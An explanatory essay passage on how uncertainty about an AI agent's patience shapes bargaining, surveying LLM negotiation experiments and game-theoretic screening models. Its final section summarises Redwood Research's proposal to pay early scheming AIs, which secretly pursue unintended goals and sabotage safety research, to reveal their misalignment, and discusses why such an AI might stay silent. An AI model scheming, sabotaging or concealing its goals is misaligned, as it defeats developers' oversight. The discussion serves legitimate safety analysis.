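Buyers were less predictable. With a true discount factor of 0.9, five of the nine models did better on average when their instructions understated their patience. With the stated factor set to 0.7, GPT-4o-mini gained about $278 and GPT-5-mini about $234. In Rubinstein's model, a bargainer never gains from looking less patient. The AI buyers may have gained because an agent with a high discount factor turns down offers it should accept, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

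The gains from tuning are probably somewhat overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings for each model, buyer type and order of moves. They ran 15 negotiations per setting, so some settings would look best by luck alone. Their statistical tests show that the setting matters, but give less evidence about which setting a particular principal should choose.

A more important limitation is that the opponent's prompt also contained the chosen discount factor. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore changed the agent's own instructions and also made the agent appear more patient to the opponent. A real opponent would not usually see the agent's prompt, and would have good reason to doubt a number that the principal could choose freely. Liang and Xu leave undisclosed patience to future work, along with the case where both principals choose their settings strategically.

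The calculation also reduces the principal's profit by a tenth or more for every round. By the paper's own argument, a delay of a few seconds actually reduces profit by much less. If the true discount factor is close to 1, the best instructions might well be different.

### Hiding the discount factor

In an earlier project, *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) built a collection of economic games for language models and hid discount factors from some of the players. The later version of the paper covers 13 models: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, four Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models, Grok 2, two Llama 3 models and Mistral Large. All are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

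In the bargaining game, two players alternate offers over $100, $10,000 or $1 million. The prompt describes discounting as inflation, which reduces the money's value to a player by 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% after each refusal. The two players may have different rates. Each knows their own, and in half of the settings they also know each other's. The models played about 33,700 of these games.

The next table shows how much hiding the other side's rate changed the results, according to the regression estimates that Shapira and colleagues report.

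| Version of the game | Change in efficiency | Change in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Long game of unknown length, with messages | +1.2 points | +3.5 points |
| Long game of unknown length, offers only | +2.2 points | +2.8 points |
| Twelve rounds, with messages | +1.6 points | +3.5 points |
| Twelve rounds, offers only | +2.9 points | +3.8 points |

Efficiency here is the sum of the two discounted payoffs as a percentage of the money being divided. Fairness is 100% for an even split and falls as the split becomes less even. Moving from a 64–36 split to a 60–40 split would raise fairness by about four percentage points.

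In Shapira and colleagues' estimates, knowing the other side's rate reduces efficiency and fairness whether or not the players can exchange messages. The reduction in efficiency is larger without messages. These estimates don't support the researchers' suggestion that the reductions occur only when players can exchange messages.

The effects are small. The average discount factor in these games is about 0.91, so agreeing one round earlier would add roughly nine points of efficiency. Hiding the discount factors raised efficiency by at most as much as agreeing a third of a round earlier would. The efficiency score also rises if fewer negotiations fail or if more of the money goes to the more patient player, so it can't show by itself whether the models made different offers or agreed sooner.

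Still, the direction of the effect is interesting, because models of private information usually predict that hiding patience will cause delay. A plausible explanation is that players make greedier offers when they know they are more patient. In a sample game from the paper, the first player loses nothing by waiting and knows that the second loses 10% a round. The first player asks for $900 of the $1,000. The second refuses and proposes an even split, which the first accepts. If the first player had not known about its advantage, it might have opened with a more equal split.

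The games in Shapira and colleagues do not test Rubinstein's 1985 model, because their parameters do not include a probability for each type. An AI bargainer whose offer is refused therefore has no stated starting belief to revise. The set-up in Liang and Xu would be easy to adapt for such a test, since the seller's prompt already includes the probability of high demand and could instead include the probabilities that the buyer's discount factor is 0.9 or 0.4.

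Shapira and colleagues also recruited 3,405 people to play their games against Gemini 1.5 Flash. In bargaining, people earned more than any of the models when they made the first offer, and much less when the model did. The likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. The correlation between the opener's first offer and final payoff was 0.63 when a model opened against a person, and 0.18 when a person opened against a model. These results combine games with known and hidden discount factors, so they don't show whether people bargained differently when they couldn't see how much the model lost by waiting.

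### Patience that the instructions do not state

Most principals will not give their agents a discount factor. They might write that the deal is urgent, or say nothing about time. Researchers have tried to estimate the discount factor implied by a model's behavior in these cases.

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues) varied patience through the prompts given to Gemini 1.0 Ultra in July 2024. Two copies of the model bargained over the price of an item, and each knew both the seller's cost and the buyer's value. In one version of the prompt, the agents were told to be patient. In another, they were told that they were busy and wanted to close the deal quickly, even at a slightly worse price.

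When both players have the same discount factor δ, Rubinstein's formula gives the first proposer a share of 1/(1 + δ). The seller always made the first offer. With the busy prompt, it received about 78% of the gain from trade, which implies a discount factor of about 0.28. With the patient prompt, it received about 63%, which implies a discount factor of about 0.59.

Even a discount factor of 0.59 implies extreme impatience. Someone who discounts at 20% a year would discount one round that heavily only if it lasted 2.6 years, and a factor of 0.28 would require a round of more than six years. The model seems unlikely to have discounted each message this heavily. In one sample conversation, two agents with the patient prompt that didn't know each other's limits exchanged ten messages before agreeing. If each message counts as a round, a discount factor of 0.59 would have left them with less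 than 1% of the gain.

Deng and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that a discount factor affects the bargaining. As they raised the buyer's value, the seller's share of the gain settled at a roughly constant level, as the formula predicts. But a rule of thumb, such as opening high and giving up a fixed fraction of the gap each time, could produce the same pattern.

Another of their results shows that this inference is fragile. They repeated the busy version, but this time the seller didn't know the buyer's value. The seller's advantage disappeared, and the average price split the gain about equally. The same formula would give a discount factor of 1 for that result, implying that the busy agents were perfectly patient. This would be a misuse of the formula, which assumes that both sides are fully informed, but an outsider who sees only prices may not know what the agents knew.

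The experiment shows that a sentence about being busy can change the price substantially. Part of that effect may come from the permission to accept a worse price rather than from anything to do with time. Deng and colleagues present their findings as a proof of concept, not a verdict on a particular model. No replication with newer models seems to have been published, although experiments by Liang and Xu confirm that explicit discount factors affect shares.

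*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measured patience outside bargaining, using a standard 27-question psychology test that offers choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. The answers give an estimate of k, where a payment D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value today. Human subjects in an earlier study had an average k of 0.013, so they valued $100 in 30 days at about $72 today. A Claude model, a Gemini model and Qwen3-8B all had a k of 0.0016, which makes the same payment worth about $95. Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025.

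By this measure the models are much more patient than people. But the score depends partly on the character the prompt describes. When the prompt told the Qwen models to answer as a heroin user, their k rose by about 60%. The questionnaire has also been in use for decades, so the models' training data may include it and discussions of how to answer it.

Anyone with a sensible discount rate should choose a later payment more often when it is larger and less often when it is further away. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including several that reason at length before answering, did not show this pattern consistently. Such models may not have a single discount factor.

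*EconEvals* (2025) measures patience by asking a model to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger amount after a month, six months, a year or five years. It reports the annual interest rate that best fits the model's choices and a reliability score for how well that rate fits. The models tested include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A separate test gives the model an interest rate and checks whether its choices follow it. Following a given rate matters more for strategic patience, because a principal can set an agent's patience only if the agent applies the rate correctly.

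### People bargaining with a model

For *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) ran laboratory sessions at the University of Osaka in March 2026. Seventy-eight people, mostly students, each played ten short games in which they bargained over 100 points. A third played against one another and the rest against OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Each game allowed up to three offers. The player who made the first and third offers had a discount factor of 0.6, and the other player had 0.4. Working backward gives the theoretical solution. The first player could claim all 100 points in the third stage, so in the second stage the other player has to offer 60 and can keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 to the other player in the first stage, so the opening offer should be 16.

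Hardly anyone offered so little. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. The model offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening proposals.

For half of the people who faced GPT-5.4, the model's earnings could affect another participant's payment. Their games ended after an average of 1.10 stages, compared with 1.22 when the model's earnings benefited nobody, mainly because they rejected fewer low offers. They accepted 97.6% of the model's offers below 50 points, compared with 86.0% in the other group. Games between people lasted 1.31 stages on average, which was not significantly different from 1.22.

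Each role came with a discount factor that everyone knew, so the experiment did not measure how patient people assume an AI agent to be. The closest measure is a survey before the games, in which people about to face the model predicted slightly later agreement than people about to face each other. They were too pessimistic, since most games ended with the first offer.

People may also offer less to an AI because they care less about what a machine earns, rather than because of any belief about its patience. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) found a similar gap in a game with more than two players, where people offered 3.3 points on average to opponents labeled human and 2.4 to those labeled AI.

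In the result most relevant to signalling, GPT-5.4 refused 41 opening offers, and in 40 of those cases its counter-offer, even if accepted, would have earned it less than the offer it refused. On average, the counter-offers gave the other player about 58 points and left about 42 for GPT-5.4, worth only 17 after discounting.

People also refused at a loss, in 11 of the 15 refusals between human players and in all 18 refusals of the model's offers when the model's earnings benefited nobody. This is usually explained by people's willingness to give up money to punish an unfair offer. Whatever the reason for GPT-5.4's refusals, they were not a sign of patience, because a refusal is poor evidence of patience if the bargainer often refuses at a loss.

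### Experiments in which time really passes

None of the bargaining results so far involves a real wait. Liang and Xu, Shapira and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues all reduced the payoffs after each refusal. Fu and colleagues describe their games as real-time only because the players responded to each other live. Deng and colleagues did not reduce the payoffs and relied on the wording of the prompt.

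A human subject who waits a week between rounds experiences the delay, but a language model doesn't. The model may have no indication that a week has passed unless the prompt or the software around it supplies the time.

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated over several issues under a strict real-time deadline. Telling the models about the time changed the results, which suggests that they often failed to keep track of it on their own. An agent with this weakness may hold out too long and lose a deal it should have made.

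Such an agent would look patient to an opponent, because it would let hours pass without improving its offer, as a bargainer who loses little by waiting would. It would do this because its input didn't include the time, and its principal might be losing money throughout. Software can easily fix this by adding the current time and the time remaining to every message, so whether the same model responds to delay could depend on which company's system it runs in.

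## How doubt about an AI agent's cost of waiting would affect human offers

No published experiment seems to have isolated how people bargain when they don't know how much an AI agent loses by waiting. So predictions have to come from the models of hidden patience, with the laboratory results as a check on how people are likely to behave.

Suppose a person is selling a small business to a company that bargains through an AI agent, and a sale would create a $30,000 gain for the two sides to divide. The seller discounts at 10% a year. The company discounts at either 20% or 5%, and its agent bargains accordingly.

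### Conceding or testing the agent

If replies are almost instant, the seller would keep $20,000 against an agent known to be impatient and $10,000 against one known to be patient. When unsure, the seller can offer the terms for a patient agent, which either kind accepts, and keep $10,000 today. The seller can instead make a screening offer that leaves $20,000 if accepted. An impatient agent accepts this offer, but a patient one refuses, stays silent for about 3.5 years (the shortest silence that an impatient agent would not copy), and then gets the terms for a patient agent. By then the seller's $10,000 is worth about $7,070 in today's money.

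The seller therefore risks losing $2,930 for a chance to gain $10,000. This is worthwhile unless the seller is more than about 77% sure that the agent is patient. In general, write s for the seller's share against a known impatient agent, k for the share against a known patient agent, and d for the fraction of its value that k keeps after the silence. Screening pays when the probability of the impatient type is above

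k(1 − d) / (s − kd)

People may well suspect an AI agent of being much more patient than this, so suppose the patient type discounts at only 1% a year. A seller who knew they faced this type would keep about $2,730. Perhaps surprisingly, the model predicts that people would give in less readily to such an opponent, because conceding would bring them so little. The seller should now make the screening offer unless they are more than about 94% sure that the agent is patient.

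At 90% confidence, for example, conceding is worth $2,730 and screening is worth about $3,490 on average. So the seller should screen, even though nine out of ten such offers would lead to about 5.0 years of silence.

### Why an agent that loses little by waiting may wait for years

The patient agent loses only about 5% of its share's value during those 5.0 years, while the seller loses about 39%. The silence has to be long enough to deter an impatient agent from passing for patient, and the impatient agent gains more from doing so as the patient type's discount rate falls. As that rate approaches zero, the silence approaches 5.5 years.

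The wait is even longer if the less patient type is also quite patient. With possible discount rates of 1% and 0.1%, the silence would have to last about 8.5 years, because an agent that discounts at 1% would copy any much shorter silence. The seller would be holding out for 9% of the gain instead of 1%.

A long standoff with a very patient agent wastes relatively little of the total gain. If the patient type discounts at 5%, the 3.5-year silence destroys about 20% of the gain in present value. At 1%, the silence lasts 5.0 years but destroys only about 8%, because most of the gain goes to the agent, which loses little by waiting. But the person's remaining share is small and loses value much faster.

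Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, discuss a similar asymmetry for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. They define costly conflict as an outcome that every party likes less than some other available outcome. The silence fits this definition because both sides would prefer to settle immediately on the terms they eventually reach. But they warn that a conflict that is costly for people might not be costly for the AGIs involved. An agent with a discount rate near zero is close to this case because it loses little by waiting, so it would have little reason to look for a faster way to prove its patience.

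### Negotiations that last hours

Most people would abandon a negotiation long before 3.5 years had passed. But if all the discount rates rise by the same factor, the times shrink by that factor, so the same calculations apply to faster negotiations with "hour" in place of "year".

A stranded driver is haggling with a towing company's agent. The driver loses 10% of the value of a deal per hour. The company loses 20% per hour if its trucks are idle, but only 1% if it has plenty of other work. The agent would have to stay silent for about 5 hours to prove that the company is busy. If all these rates were a tenth as high, the agent would have to stay silent for about two days. The driver's threshold is 94% in both cases.

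This only works if the company can also lose value quickly. If it discounted at 20% a year at most while the driver lost 10% an hour, the formula would give the company more than 99.9% of the gain whichever type it was, so the driver's doubt about its patience would hardly matter. If delay destroys the thing being sold, as with fresh fish, both sides bear some of the loss, however patient the software is.

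### Other models predict less delay, or more

The 77% and 94% thresholds assume Admati and Perry's rule that the seller cannot improve its offer during the silence. The other models covered so far predict different results for the business sale. In the table, the seller opens with a tough demand unless it is more confident than the figure shown that the agent is patient.

| Model | Confidence needed to concede (patient rate 5%) | Confidence needed to concede (patient rate 1%) | Silence of a patient agent |
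|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's 1985 solution with rapid offers | 60% | 90% | Almost none |
| Agent can choose a long silence | 77% | 94% | 3.5 or 5.0 years |
| Rare stubborn types that speak immediately | Always concedes | Always concedes | Almost none |
| Rare stubborn types that may wait | 52% | 86% | 4.6 or 5.3 years |

The last two rows apply the results of Abreu and colleagues, assuming that stubborn types are extremely rare. If those types always state their demands immediately, the outcome is Coasean, however unlikely the patient type is. With a patient rate of 1%, the seller would lose most of what it could have had, just because the agent might be patient.

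If stubborn types may wait before speaking, long standoffs return. The seller concedes somewhat faster than under Admati and Perry's rule, because a patient agent eventually asks for more and some impatient agents also stay silent.

People could reasonably think that an AI agent might be running a program that says nothing until Thursday and then makes one fixed demand, since such a program is easy to write. This favors the model with waiting. But a program that states its demand at once and never changes it is even easier to write, so what people expect would matter more than what is technically possible.

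Software could also make Admati and Perry's rule more realistic. A company could set its agent to ignore all messages for a fixed period, so that the seller could not end the silence with a better offer. An impatient company could do the same, but it would lose more from the wait, so delay would still signal patience. If the company could secretly reopen the channel, the seller would have less reason to believe the commitment.

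### How people might depart from the models

Existing results for people and AI agents suggest reasons for both more and less disagreement. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, people offered GPT-5.4 slightly less than they offered other people, and they refused more of its low offers when its earnings benefited nobody. People may be more willing to risk a standoff when they see no human on the other side.

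Equal-split norms have the opposite effect. If being recognized as patient were worth as little as it was in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a silence of under four months would deter an impatient agent. The seller's threshold would be only slightly lower, at about 70% instead of 77%, but the seller could gain at most about 3% of the pie by screening, so many people would probably not bother to do it.

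### Pauses that have nothing to do with patience

A silent agent may be waiting deliberately, or its server may have failed. Outages rarely matter if the agent must stay silent for years to signal patience, but they can easily last a few hours, so they matter more if a silence of that length is enough.

Suppose the driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the towing company is patient. A patient agent always goes silent after a screening offer, and an impatient agent accepts unless an outage stops it, which happens one time in ten. After a silence, the probability that the company is patient is

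0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 53%

Without outages, the probability of patience after a silence would be 100%. Outages weaken this signal, so the driver would have good reason to refuse the patient type's terms when the agent came back, and a patient company would gain less by waiting. If the two types were equally likely initially, the same outages would matter much less, and a silence would raise the probability of patience to 91%.

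An outage could also help an impatient company by making it look patient, much as the late arrival of ransom money helped the negotiators in Algiers.

A statement that the pause was deliberate would be weak evidence, since any company would like the driver to believe it. A trustworthy log showing that the agent had read the offer and was running normally would rule out a fault, but the driver would still have to infer from the length of the silence whether waiting cost the company little.

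Some agents are slow because they don't know how much time has passed. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, two copies of a GPT-5.1 model negotiated a hiring contract with a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Some pairs learned only the total time at the start, while others also received the remaining time at every turn. The pairs with updates closed more deals under every time limit. They used about as many words, 634 on average compared with 627, and made offers of similar quality.

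Refusals are also hard to interpret. Liang and Xu found that the most capable models took 3.25 rounds on average to reach agreement, compared with 2.75 for the weakest group. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable ones never did. An agent that accepts quickly may therefore be making a mistake rather than showing impatience, and one that keeps refusing may just be using a more capable model.

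Even a deliberate silence may mean that the agent's company has little to gain from the deal, rather than that it is patient. In Cramton's model, the bargainer with less to gain waits longer. A seller who hears nothing from the agent may therefore be dealing with a company that could walk away.

Konovalov and Krajbich found that people's hesitation reveals how tempting an offer was. A company can remove this clue by programming its agent to send every reply after the same interval. The seller could then learn about patience only from an additional, deliberate delay.

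### Instructions to be patient

So far the agent has bargained according to its company's real cost of delay. But an agent's prompt determines how patiently it bargains, so a company in a hurry can tell its agent to behave like the patient type. Such an agent would refuse the screening offer and stay silent while its company lost money.

The seller therefore has to estimate how likely the agent is to *act* patient, which may be much higher than the chance that the company is patient. Suppose half of all companies are impatient, and half of those tell their agents to act patient. Then 75% of agents would refuse a screening offer. This is just below the 77% threshold, so the seller would still make the offer. Standoffs would occur in 75% of negotiations, compared with 50% if no company exaggerated. If slightly more companies exaggerated, the seller would concede at the start and the standoffs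 would disappear.

In the basic example, a silence of the full 3.5 years is just long enough to cancel what an impatient company gains from exaggeration. The company would benefit only if the seller gave in sooner, or if so many others exaggerated that sellers stopped testing agents. A company in a hurry also has a strong reason to check on its agent and change the prompt, so some of these standoffs would end early.

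An agent's claim that its instructions tell it to be patient is cheap talk. If the seller can read the instructions, it knows how the agent will behave while they remain in force, but it learns little about how long the company can wait. If nobody can change the instructions until a certain date, they are a commitment. The company's real discount rate then affects only how much the company loses from delay, and the seller must either accept the agent's terms or wait for that date.

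An agent with a permanently fixed demand is literally a stubborn type, and such agents might be much more common than stubborn people. Suppose the person demands 60% of the pie and the agent demands 70%, as the uninformed and informed parties did in the earlier contest. Suppose also that the person has a 1% chance of being stubborn, and that the agent, if it isn't stubborn, is equally likely to be patient or impatient. Under the formula in the 2011 draft by Abreu and colleagues, the probability that the person concedes immediately is about 16% if the agent also has a 1% chance of being stubborn, and about 85% if the agent's chance is 10%.

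Fixed instructions can therefore shorten standoffs by making people give up sooner, but they can also prevent agreement if a person refuses to be bullied or sends an equally inflexible agent. A company that fixes its demand before learning what the other side has done runs a serious risk of getting no deal.

### Letting the other side inspect the agent

Inspecting an agent's discount rate could replace delay as the signal of its patience. In the business sale with possible rates of 20% and 5%, a patient company that could prove its rate would get $20,000 immediately. If it has to wait 3.5 years, the same sum is worth only about $16,820 to it today. The seller would also gain from the proof, because it would have $10,000 today instead of the equivalent of $7,070.

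*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes why voluntary disclosure can spread, a process economists call unravelling. The company with the most favorable information reveals it. The company with the next most favorable information then has a reason to do the same, because the seller will assume that any company that stays quiet has something worse to report. Eventually only the impatient type has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the seller can tell from its silence that it is impatient.

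The same report argues that greater intelligence alone would not solve the bargaining problem. A more capable AI agent that doesn't know what its opponent will accept must still weigh better terms against the risk of refusal. But AI agents may have better ways to disclose information than people do. Machines can read their code, and researchers are developing tools to interpret their internal workings, as well as cryptographic methods to verify claims about them. The report cites a 2023 result by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton showing that new efficient equilibria become possible when agents can reveal private information on condition that doing so won't leave them worse off.

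But companies have good reasons to refuse a full inspection, because the prompt that states the agent's patience may also state the highest price it can pay. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses the general problem that parties cannot credibly promise not to exploit information once they have seen it. This discourages them from sharing information that would help them both, and nondisclosure agreements require expensive monitoring and lawsuits after the fact. In the business sale, a patient company gains about $3,180 by proving its patience immediately. If the seller could use the company's maximum price to extract more than that, the company would do better to stay silent for 3.5 years.

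A refusal to be inspected is then weak evidence of impatience, so unravelling may never begin. One solution would be a trusted inspector who reads the whole prompt but reports only the discount factor. The inspector would have to confirm that the company was running the agent with that prompt and could not replace the prompt the next day. To establish economic patience, the inspector would instead need to examine the company, for example its cash reserves and contractual deadlines.

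If inspection became cheap and reliable, it could make long silences unnecessary. A patient company and the seller would both gain, while an impatient company would lose whenever it could otherwise have passed for patient. Companies that often need deals quickly would therefore have a reason to oppose an inspection standard.

### Deals with misaligned AIs

In some proposed negotiations, the AI would bargain for itself. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers AI systems that secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend but are too weak to take over. It suggests that a developer could pay such an AI to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security flaws. Since an AI cannot currently own property or sign contracts, a foundation would hold the money and spend it on the AI's behalf.

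The developer might not be able to verify for years whether the AI kept its side of the deal, so Redwood Research expects to hold most of the payment in escrow until better tools can examine the AI's motives and past behavior. This would suit an AI with a low discount rate but would fail if the AI strongly preferred to use resources now.

The AI's choice between early and late payment could reveal its patience without delaying agreement. Suppose a developer offers $1 million now or $2 million in ten years. The later payment is worth about $1.2 million today to an AI that discounts at 5% a year and $270,000 to one that discounts at 20%, so only the more patient AI should choose to wait.

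But an AI that doubts the developer's promise will also want to be paid early. If it discounts at 5% and expects a 15% chance each year that the developer will abandon the promise, it values the later payment as if it trusted the promise and discounted at 20%, so the developer could not tell distrust from impatience. To make up for that much distrust over ten years, the developer would have to promise about 4.5 times as much, and Redwood Research notes that implausibly high offers may be less credible. Redwood recommends immediate payments where the AI can immediately demonstrate better behavior, which would also help developers build a record of keeping their word.

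An AI might be willing to wait decades for payment but have only months to make a deal. Redwood Research expects early misaligned systems to become obsolete as developers build more capable successors. An obsolete AI may have little left to offer. A developer that knew about this deadline could use it to demand better terms.

Silence would be a poor signal of patience in these negotiations because the developer controls when the AI runs, so the AI may be silent only because someone has switched it off. By default, the AI also forgets each negotiation, so it cannot easily build a reputation by refusing several offers. A developer could make different offers to fresh copies and look for the lowest offer that any copy accepts.

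These disadvantages give the AI a reason not to start negotiating. Redwood Research applies the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 argument about war, that rational opponents can fail to agree because they have private information and incentives to misrepresent it. An AI that asks about payment for admitting misalignment has already revealed information that endangers it. It may stay silent until it trusts the developer not to exploit the admission, however much it wants a deal.

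Redwood Research also discusses Robert Powell's point that a credible commitment about how the developer will use what it learns could solve this problem. For example, the developer could let the AI reason privately during negotiations and compensate an AI that reveals itself. Without such protection, a developer that offers a deal and gets no reply cannot tell whether the AI is patient, afraid to answer, or not misaligned.
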